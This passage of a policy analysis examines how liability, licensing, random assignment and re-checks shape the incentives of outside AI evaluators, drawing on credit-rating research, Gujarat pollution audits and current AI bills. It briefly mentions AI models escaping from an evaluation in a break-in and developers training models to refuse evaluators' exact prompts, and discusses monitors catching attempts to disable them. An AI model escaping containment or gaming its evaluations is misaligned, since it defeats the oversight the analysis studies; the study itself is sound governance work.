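After adjusting for differences between companies, they found that the odds of a rating below investment grade (the level that marks a bond as relatively safe) were 1.19 times as high after the law. The odds of a "false warning", a rating below that level for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Downgrades also became less informative to investors. The average fall in a bond's price around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the law to 0.65% after it, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from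 2.46% to 1.25%.

The change was largest in industries where Moody's and S&P faced little competition from Fitch and so had the most valuable reputations to protect. The odds of a false warning in those industries rose about eightfold. If the law had mainly corrected inflated ratings, the change should have been largest in the other industries, where competition had inflated ratings most.

However, "false warning" is a harsh name for some of these ratings, because a rating just below investment grade does not predict that the company will default within a year. The unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% because companies' finances improved after the recession, so the reported increase depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for that improvement. Dimitrov and colleagues got the same result when they counted defaults over two years and when they looked only at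 much lower ratings.

The study also cannot show whether liability reduced false passes. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so there were no false passes to count. The sample excluded the structured products whose inflated ratings had prompted the law.

Another part of the act made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for a new bond. Agencies reacted more visibly to this part, refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for structured products. An AI evaluator facing similar liability could refuse to let a developer cite its findings in a system card, which would leave the public with only the developer's own tests.

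Later findings on how the law affected the quality of ratings are mixed. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2023) examined 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014. It found that downgrades of simple bonds moved prices more after the law than before the financial crisis, which suggests that those ratings had become more informative. Ratings of complex bonds, such as those issued by financial companies, did not improve.

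The two studies use different starting points. The "before" period in Dimitrov and colleagues' study includes the crisis, when Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades moved prices the most. Some of the later decline may therefore reflect the end of the crisis, although Dimitrov and colleagues tried to adjust for economic conditions. Jankowitsch and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Toscano that found ratings were more informative after the law.

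Even the improvement for simple bonds may not be due to liability alone. Dodd-Frank also began to remove rules that rewarded investors for holding highly rated bonds. The gains came mainly from bonds that insurers and mutual funds held in small amounts. Those investors still had reasons to want high ratings. Jankowitsch and colleagues suggest that complex bonds remained too expensive to investigate for the new penalties to make it worthwhile. If so, liability would be least likely to improve evaluations of systems that are expensive to investigate, such as frontier models.

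Excessive caution also hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the law, relative to similar unrated companies.

### The evaluators that liability does not deter

Liability reduces how often evaluators give way to self-interest, but the peer review result still holds because each remaining lenient verdict has as large an effect as before. In the earlier formula f = x × k, liability lowers k, the proportion of verdicts in which an evaluator with something to gain is lenient. If every evaluator has something to gain and liability cuts k from 10% to 2%, the chance of a false pass falls from 14.5% to 6.9%, assuming that honest evaluators still miss 5% of unsafe systems.

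A reduction that large is plausible where errors soon come to light and evaluators can pay the damages. Neither condition is likely to hold for the rare, severe harms from frontier AI. Liability is least likely to deter evaluators with few assets and little future business to lose.

A developer can look for these evaluators. In the earlier example, 20% of evaluators were lenient and the developer picked one from five, which gave an unsafe system a 67% chance of passing. If liability deterred half of the lenient evaluators, the chance would still be 41%. Liability would have to deter almost four in five of them to lower the chance to 20%, the same as with a random draw and no liability.

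Heavy penalties could even help evaluators with few assets to win business. Suppose the penalty is $10 billion, 1% of systems are unsafe, an honest evaluator misses 5% of those, and p is 5%. An evaluator able to pay in full would have to add

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 × $10 billion = $250,000

to the price of each assessment to cover its honest mistakes. An evaluator with $20 million in assets would need to add only $500, because it could never lose more than it owns. Unless the law required both to carry insurance, the one with less to lose could charge less.

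## What the law attaches to an AI evaluation in late 2026

Lawmakers have begun to settle when a developer needs an outside evaluation, who performs it and what legal effect the result has. Few rules address evaluators' mistakes, and no American or European rule on frontier AI appears to require evaluators to carry insurance. The table compares four arrangements already adopted, two proposals before the US Congress and one proposal that failed in California.

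| Arrangement | Must there be an outside evaluation? | Who picks and pays? | What follows from a pass or a fail? | What can a mistaken evaluator lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary, under a binding act) | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Nothing automatic, but the regulator can act on a fail | Nothing beyond ordinary law |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No, but developers must disclose how they use outsiders | Developer | Nothing automatic | Nothing beyond ordinary law |
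| Connecticut's pilot (from October 2027) | No | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | A pass can be evidence in some private lawsuits | State approval |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Promised by six companies | Developer | The company's board oversees any repairs | Nothing beyond ordinary law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Yes for the largest developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | The government sees the report and can suspend a model in an emergency | Its licence, and damages only for wilful misconduct |
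| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, by the government | Government picks | The government could block a dangerous model | Little, under general federal law |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | No | Developer | A pass would have shielded the developer from lawsuits | State accreditation |

Ordinary law here means the general rules on contracts and negligence, which apply to evaluators unless a statute exempts them.

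### Europe's code and California's disclosure law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require outside testers. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 also promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

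A bad result does not stop a release by itself, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the developer faces these penalties. The AI Act uses notified bodies, the kind of certifier that TÜV Rheinland was for breast implants, only for some high-risk systems. Evaluators of general-purpose models have no licence that could be revoked.

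California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could truthfully report that none were. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Because these fines apply only to developers, an evaluator would not be fined for careless findings, though a developer could be fined for misrepresenting them.

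An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California still wants mandatory audits, while its lawmakers are learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is a scope that is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that made employers audit AI hiring tools. The law appears to have covered too little to change what employers did. Even an honest evaluator can have no effect under such a law, when the dangerous part of the system lies outside the audit.

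### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord lists four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

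The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies added dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. A company may also choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls under audit, so an auditor that objects to a weak standard would be challenging the company that has just hired it.

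Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence. It also doesn't specify who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave this gap. For example, it wouldn't stop a developer from buying Apollo's planned tools for monitoring AI agents and then hiring Apollo as its external auditor, in which case Apollo would be judging controls it had sold.

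A June 2026 executive order also lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for 30 days before release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026). Government testers don't need another contract from the developer, which removes one reason for leniency. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and 30 days is shorter than the six weeks planned for Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

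### Connecticut's five verifiers

Connecticut is the first state to attach a legal benefit to passing an AI evaluation. Its pilot is part of a consumer protection law, listed as Public Act 26-100 in UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and developers decide whether to use one.

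The legislature's research office says each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, the metrics for judging whether a model meets it, and a target for each metric (OLR, 2026). Fathom, which campaigned for the law, instead describes the IVOs as applying safety standards set by the state. In practice, the state approves or rejects standards that the IVOs write. If it approves five different standards, a developer can choose the easiest to meet, even if every evaluator is honest.

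A developer can present a certificate as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage caused by the AI model, provided that the IVO had approval to assess that risk. It cannot do so if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. This last condition gives the IVO some power over its client, because a developer that ignores a required correction loses the benefit it paid for. When the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, the certificate is inadmissible and creates no presumption in the developer's favour.

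The commissioner can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, if the IVO is not independent, or if a serious flaw in its methods leads to a verified model causing the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent. OLR mentions no immunity for IVOs in its analysis, so an injured person could also try to sue one for negligence. Suspension or revocation is more likely than damages because the commissioner can act against a misleading process before anyone is injured.

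The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. By then the department can learn whether developers take part, but 15 months is much too short to learn whether the IVOs miss rare and severe dangers.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would make outside evaluation compulsory. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its July 2026 text has two separate requirements.

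Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. This rule would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor if Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire, but it would not stop OpenAI from doing so, because it doesn't cover a rival's stake in the auditor.

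The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge both whether the framework is good enough and whether the company complies with it. It would report at least every six months, covering models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

The IVO sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide an unfavourable report or withdraw quietly, as companies could in METR's 2026 pilot. The department can also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which raises the chance of discovering a lenient IVO before anyone is hurt. However, the developer still picks its IVO, and the bill's section on IVOs does not stop it from switching to another licensed IVO after a harsh report. Future regulations on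 conflicts of interest could prevent such switching.

A failing result does not automatically stop a release. The developer must answer the IVO's recommendations within 14 days, and the IVO then gives its opinion on that answer. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules on access, reporting and disclosure. The text does not list a fine for rejecting the IVO's advice, though regulations could require corrective action.

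The standard leaves a lot of room for a lenient verdict. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. An IVO that expects $5 billion in benefits could pass the model, while one that expects $500 million could not. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite verdicts because their economic forecasts differ.

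### A licence at risk, but few lawsuits

Under the July text, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer's failure to make the repair was to blame. This rewards written warnings and might encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem, but a vague list would not protect them, because the recommended repair must have been adequate.

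Fathom argues that the power to revoke licences holds IVOs accountable. That depends on how many IVOs there are. If only two can assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave those developers dependent on the other IVO. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of licensed IVOs and their capacity.

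The same bill would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, the victim would have to show that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

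Carelessness alone would never make an IVO liable. A similar immunity would have defeated the French claims against TÜV in the implant case, because TÜV's fault was a failure of prudence and vigilance. Even deliberate leniency would not always make an IVO liable. If it knowingly passed a model that then caused $5 billion of damage in a cyberattack but injured nobody, it would owe the victims nothing. The bill forbids IVOs to make knowing misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its licence and possibly being prosecuted under the general law against lying to the federal government.

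A reasonable argument for immunity is that if one mistake could bankrupt them, some AI evaluators might refuse to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), and those that did become IVOs might be too cautious. Rating agencies similarly refused to let their ratings be quoted after the Dodd-Frank Act.

The immunity removes more deterrence when an IVO has more assets to lose. Suppose that a false pass is worth $5 million to an IVO and its licence is worth $60 million in future profit. With immunity, the false pass pays if the chance of losing the licence is below about 8.3%. If the IVO could also lose $20 million of assets in court whenever it lost its licence, that threshold would fall to 6.3%. The licence therefore provides most of the deterrence for a small IVO. But for a large accounting firm with $2 billion at risk, the threshold without immunity would be about 0.24%, so the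 immunity would remove most of the deterrence for an evaluator that could afford to compensate victims.

The auditors who check whether large developers comply with their own frameworks would neither get this immunity nor need a licence, so their incentives would be nearly the opposite of an IVO's.

These details may have changed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes co-sponsor Lori Trahan's revised version of the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

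### Evaluators on the government's payroll

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to the same article in Transformer, it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer to renew a contract, so it has less to gain immediately from a lenient verdict. Unless the act changed the general federal rules on liability, a lenient verdict would also carry little legal risk. Under those rules, an injured person usually cannot sue federal employees for negligence in their official work and must instead sue the government, which keeps its immunity for many decisions that involve judgement. The evaluators' remaining incentives would come from their careers, including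 the prospect of a job at a company they had assessed.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans from mid-2026 with an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic wanted licensed evaluators and a government able to block or deter the release of any model the evaluators found unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI's plan would have let developers hire their own auditors and given the government only an advisory role. Fathom supports licensing and criticises OpenAI's plan as the weakest of the three. The difference affects the earlier calculation of false passes because, under OpenAI's plan, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator or overrule a strict one.

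### What a shield is worth to a developer

SB 813 would have gone further than Connecticut's law by protecting developers from lawsuits for injury or damage if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by California's attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in 2026 but that similar proposals are likely to return, and that Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

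Legal protection gives a developer another reason to want a pass, and the strength of that protection varies. If a certificate is only evidence, the jury weighs it with the other evidence. If it creates a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the victim proves otherwise, for instance by showing that the developer hid a test result from the evaluator. If it grants full immunity, the victim loses even if the developer was careless.

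Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing harm that leads to a $10 billion claim, and victims would win 60% of such cases if the model had no certificate. The developer's expected cost is then 0.01 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $60 million. The table shows how much a pass would save the developer at invented success rates, both for this model and for a safer one with a 0.01% chance of the same harm.

| Effect of the certificate | Chance that the victims win | Value of a pass for the risky model | Value of a pass for the safer model |
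|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 50% | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 30% | $30 million | $0.3 million |
| Full immunity | 0% | $60 million | $0.6 million |

The same certificate is worth 100 times as much for the risky model. A shield is therefore most valuable to the developers whose models most need a strict evaluator, and they can afford to pay the most for a lenient one. Stronger protection increases the amount they can afford, which makes evaluator shopping more profitable.

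A shield also reduces how much a developer gains from making its model safer after certification. Without a certificate, halving the chance of harm from the risky model saves $30 million in expected damages. With the presumption, it saves $15 million. With full immunity it saves nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit no longer gives the developer a reason to make the model safer, though regulators, customers and its own conscience may.

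Whether the law grants a presumption or full immunity also affects the chance of catching a lenient evaluator. Victims trying to overcome a presumption have reason to demand the evaluator's notes, drafts and messages to the developer, and a court may order their release. Full immunity usually ends the case before that stage, so a lenient verdict would stay hidden even if the law let victims sue the evaluator.

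California's SB 813 would have shielded the certified developer, while the federal FRONTIER Act would give the IVO immunity and leave the developer open to lawsuits. A law that protected both could leave people harmed by a certified model with nobody to sue.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case concerns what OpenAI built as the developer and how well the company contained it.

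If an outside evaluator had approved those safeguards a month before the attack, OpenAI could point to the approval as evidence that it had taken care. California could answer that the evaluation was careless, and might win, but the judgment would be against OpenAI. A victim such as Hugging Face would need to win a separate claim against the evaluator to collect damages from it. OpenAI might also sue the evaluator for poor work, if their contract allowed it.

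Connecticut's rule would make the approval even less useful to the developer, because a certificate would be inadmissible in a case brought by the state's attorney general, however careful the evaluator had been.

A developer's liability can still influence the evaluator indirectly. If the evaluator had warned in writing that the models could escape, the attack would be much easier to call foreseeable. If that warning raised the victims' chance of winning from 60% to 90% in the earlier $10 billion example, a developer that released the risky model anyway would face another $30 million in expected damages. Liability thus encourages some developers to heed warnings and others to avoid them by hiring evaluators that write vague reports.

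The break-in also shows that running a test can cause harm, since the models escaped from an evaluation. OpenAI ran that test, but if an outside evaluator had run it on its own computers, a victim could have accused the evaluator of failing to contain the models. That threat would encourage evaluators to build safer test environments, but it would not make their verdicts stricter.

### Which evaluators have something to lose?

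Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose the right to do verification work if it gave a lenient verdict. This threat would be strongest for an IVO that relied on that work for its income. Connecticut's IVOs will face a similar but probably weaker threat from 2027. Developers don't have to use them, so state approval may not be worth much, and an IVO with other business could survive without it. In both cases, the penalty depends on the regulator noticing bad work and being willing to reduce an already small supply of evaluators.

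Evaluators under the EU code and SB 53 are closer to journal referees, because these rules give no one the power to suspend them. Regulators can punish the developer for unsafe or misleading conduct, which may make the developer want a more careful evaluation. Unlike most referees, these evaluators sign their reports, so a public mistake can damage their reputation.

The accord's auditors are the closest of all to the referees in Thurner and Hanel's model. A company can satisfy the accord with any auditor it considers independent, and neither the accord nor its December deadlines carry a penalty for a careless report. An auditor might still face a lawsuit under ordinary law, though the obstacles are large. More immediately, it risks losing the next contract if its report is strict.

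## Ways to reduce the harm, and the evidence for them

The best evidence on how to stop auditors from pleasing the companies that hire them comes from factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of a group of polluting plants, changed the audit rules for them, and compared them with the other half.

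### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The scheme already had safeguards like those that reformers now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

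These safeguards did not prevent false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped measurements and invented the readings. The board did not trust the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. For 233 of them, the rules changed for two years. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, which the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants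 at the same places.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 29% is a share of all audits, including those of plants that met the limit, so a plant that broke the limit had a higher than 29% chance of a false pass.

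About six months after the last audits, average plant pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under one set with its work under the other. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than merely replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the earlier formula f = x × k, it reduced the share of lenient verdicts (f) by giving them less to gain from leniency and more reason to resist it.

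The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or re-checking achieved separately, because each plant got the whole package or none of it. Pay for accuracy started a year later and seems to have improved reporting further, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for that step.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, auditors could accept both the higher pay and a bribe. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. A government that adopted only central payment for AI evaluators could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

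### Re-checking a verdict on an AI model

A verdict on a frontier model is harder to re-check than a pollution reading, which can be checked by repeating a standard measurement at the same pipe. The verdict often has no single correct answer; OpenAI, for example, had two defensible scores for Astra's hands-on biology knowledge. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with the re-checker, they might try to guess the re-checker's opinion, which would make the evaluators' mistakes more alike.

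Re-checks work better when the original claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. A second team could test the claim that a monitor catches 95% of attempts to disable it, but could do little with a report that only lists tests and draws no conclusion.

Re-checks could also provide much of the deterrence that liability provides poorly. Suppose a second team examines 20% of verdicts and recognises 80% of the lenient ones it examines. A lenient evaluator then has a 16% chance of being discovered. In the earlier example of a $5 million false pass, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 16% would cut the penalty needed for deterrence from $100 million to about $31 million. Re-checks would also catch the false pass within weeks, without someone having to be hurt first.

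If six developers each had two outside assessments a year, re-checking a fifth of them would mean only two or three extra assessments. But each re-check would need another qualified team with the same access as the first, and more outsiders would see the developer's secrets.

Planting faults for evaluators to find would take fewer staff. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could give evaluators a model with a hidden ability that the regulator already knows about. Repeated misses would be a reason to stop relying on an evaluator's verdicts, though a miss would not necessarily mean the evaluator was dishonest.

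The law required the audits in Gujarat, and the board could punish plants for what the audits revealed. Even so, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, with little difference between the two groups. Changing evaluators' incentives does not stop a developer from avoiding evaluation altogether, and it does little if nobody acts on a bad verdict.

### Assigned auditors in South Korea

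South Korea regularly assigns auditors to listed companies. Under a rule that first applied to accounts for 2020, a listed company generally chooses its own auditor for six years, and the financial regulator then designates one for the next three. During those three years, an auditor does not risk losing the client by being strict. The rule may also make auditors more careful in the other six, because another auditor will eventually take over the accounts and might find what they overlooked.

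After Enron, the United States considered a weaker measure, compulsory rotation of auditors. Three former heads of the SEC supported it, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client, but the client can still choose a lenient successor. Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented false reports.

Assigning auditors can be expensive, because the client cannot bargain over fees by threatening to hire someone else. An assigned auditor may also know little about the client's industry. In the Gujarat experiment, the fee was almost twice what plants normally paid, though the normal fee was too low for honest work. Lack of expertise was less of a problem there, because every auditor knew how to measure the same pollutants.

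The loss of expertise could be serious for frontier AI. If an evaluator needs two weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, that takes up a third of a six-week assessment but little more than 1% of a three-year assignment. A long assignment therefore suits AI better than drawing a new evaluator for every model.

Evaluators may grow loyal to a company they work with for years. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since auditors there became much more honest when their incentives changed. However, they spent only about three days a year at each plant.

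### What a journal's editor can do

If nobody can change the referees' incentives, an editor can still try to limit the damage. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer tested several ways of doing so in their version of Thurner and Hanel's model, with selfish referees who accept mediocre papers. None fully restored the journal's quality.

| Editor's method | Effect on accepted quality | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
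| Ask a third referee to break ties | Up to 10 percentile points better | More good papers rejected |
| Decide on very good and poor papers without referees | Much better when selfish referees are common | Fewer good papers rejected |
| Exclude referees who often disagree with others | Better | More work for the remaining referees |
| Match papers with referees who do better work | Little change | Far fewer good papers rejected |
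| Let authors revise rejected papers | Slightly worse | Far fewer good papers rejected |

If a third referee breaks the tie when two disagree, the decision is in effect a majority vote of three. If 10% of evaluators are lenient and the rest never make mistakes, an unsafe system's chance of passing falls from 10% with one random evaluator to 2.8% with the majority vote. But if 60% are lenient, the chance rises from 60% to about 65%. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer similarly found that tie-breaking helps as long as selfish referees do not make up much more than half of the pool.

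The method would need few extra AI evaluations. Suppose 20% of evaluators are lenient and 5% of systems are unsafe. Two randomly chosen evaluators would disagree about only 1.6% of all systems. With a third evaluator breaking ties, an unsafe system would have a 10.4% chance of passing. However, the third evaluator must also be chosen at random. If the developer could pick a lenient one, an unsafe system would pass whenever at least one of the first two evaluators was lenient, which happens 36% of the time.

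Deciding without referees was among the most effective methods. The editor accepted papers in the top tenth and rejected those below the median. Most of the benefit came from the rejections. By the shortcut, about 65% of the papers that a rational referee accepts are below the median, so the editor never gives that referee a chance to let them in. (When selfish referees were very rare, the method lowered quality, because the impartial referees had stricter standards than the editor.)

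The AI equivalent would be a set of minimum tests that no evaluator could waive. A regulator could forbid the release of any model that failed one of them, regardless of the other evidence. Automatically approving models that do well on fixed tests would be much riskier, because a model could still have a dangerous ability that none of the tests measures. The developer could not take the editor's role, because the method relies on the editor being unbiased and having good judgement.

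Excluding suspect referees works in the simulation because editors share their records and impartial referees never disagree with each other, so a referee who disagrees with the other referee at least half the time is probably selfish. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer point out that real referees also disagree honestly and that journals rarely share such records.

In AI evaluation, a lenient evaluator could go unnoticed for years. In the same example, it would disagree with a randomly chosen partner only when a system was unsafe and the partner was honest, which is 4% of the time, so it would have a 66% chance of completing ten joint assessments without a disagreement. Giving evaluators systems with planted faults would expose it faster. Excluding lenient evaluators would also strain a small field, because removing two of twelve equally busy evaluators would give each of the others 20% more work.

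Matching papers with suitable referees reduces the number of good papers that jealous referees reject, but it does nothing about referees who accept poor work. Similarly, keeping a developer's rivals from evaluating its AI systems would do more to prevent good systems from failing than to prevent inferior ones from passing.

Revision failed to improve the journal because it mainly helped papers of borderline quality. The analogy with journals is weak here, because an AI developer that repairs a dangerous fault makes its model safer. But a developer could make a repair that only improves the test result, for example by training the model to refuse the evaluator's exact prompts. Using a new set of tests after each repair would make this harder.

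### Central funding without central assignment

Several proposals would stop AI evaluators from depending on a single developer's money. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends shared funding in which no funder is indispensable to an evaluator and AI companies hold no seats on its board. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of steam boiler safety, as a model for building trusted institutions before a disaster. Established institutions can still miss basic warning signs, as TÜV Rheinland did when it failed to notice PIP's missing gel.

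The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The table shows why it matters who assigns evaluators, as well as who pays them. It assumes that 20% of evaluators are lenient when developers pay them and that central funding would halve that share, an invented figure. It also assumes that honest evaluators never make mistakes and that a developer picking its own evaluator can tell which of five candidates are lenient.

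| Who pays? | Chance of a false pass if the developer picks | Chance of a false pass with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 67% | 20% |
| A central fund | 41% | 10% |

In this example, random assignment alone helps more than central funding alone, because developers could still look for the remaining lenient evaluators even if the central fund were generous.

The clearinghouse's main weakness compared with Gujarat is that it would rely on voluntary fees. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out. If joining brought no advantage, careful developers might join while the riskiest did not. Government contracts that required an audit from the clearinghouse could give developers a reason to join, but only those that wanted the contracts.

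The clearinghouse would also choose the evaluators, as an editor chooses referees, so its independence matters more than any one evaluator's. The Federation of American Scientists warns that partisan influence on federal agencies is growing. A published lottery among qualified evaluators would be harder to influence than case-by-case choices by officials.

A lottery needs several suitable candidates. About a dozen organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, but they specialise in different risks, and some share staff and donors. If only two can test whether a model evades its monitors, a draw between them offers little protection, and both might have worked for the developer before. A central fund could enlarge the pool over time by paying for training and equipment that no single evaluation would cover.

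### AEF-1 and its critic

The Forum published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists the standard among the projects METR staff contributed to. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules that outsiders are supposed to use to judge their independence. That makes the rules practical, but it also gives the evaluators a reason to write rules they can meet themselves.

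AEF-1 changes an evaluator's incentives mainly through disclosure. It requires that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly discloses any relevant conflicts of interest, and it includes a checklist covering specific ties. An evaluator that expects readers to see its ties may avoid some of them, or take more care to show that they did not affect its work. AEF-1 does not change the evaluator's fee, its access or the developer's power to choose it.

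Bak-Coleman objects that the standard runs to about 19 pages yet ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. The policy that many medical journals follow takes about one page. Almost all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and about a third cite the Forum's own circle. Bak-Coleman's main criticism, apart from the gaps in the employment question described earlier, is that the rule on control mentions only the developer under evaluation. A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held.

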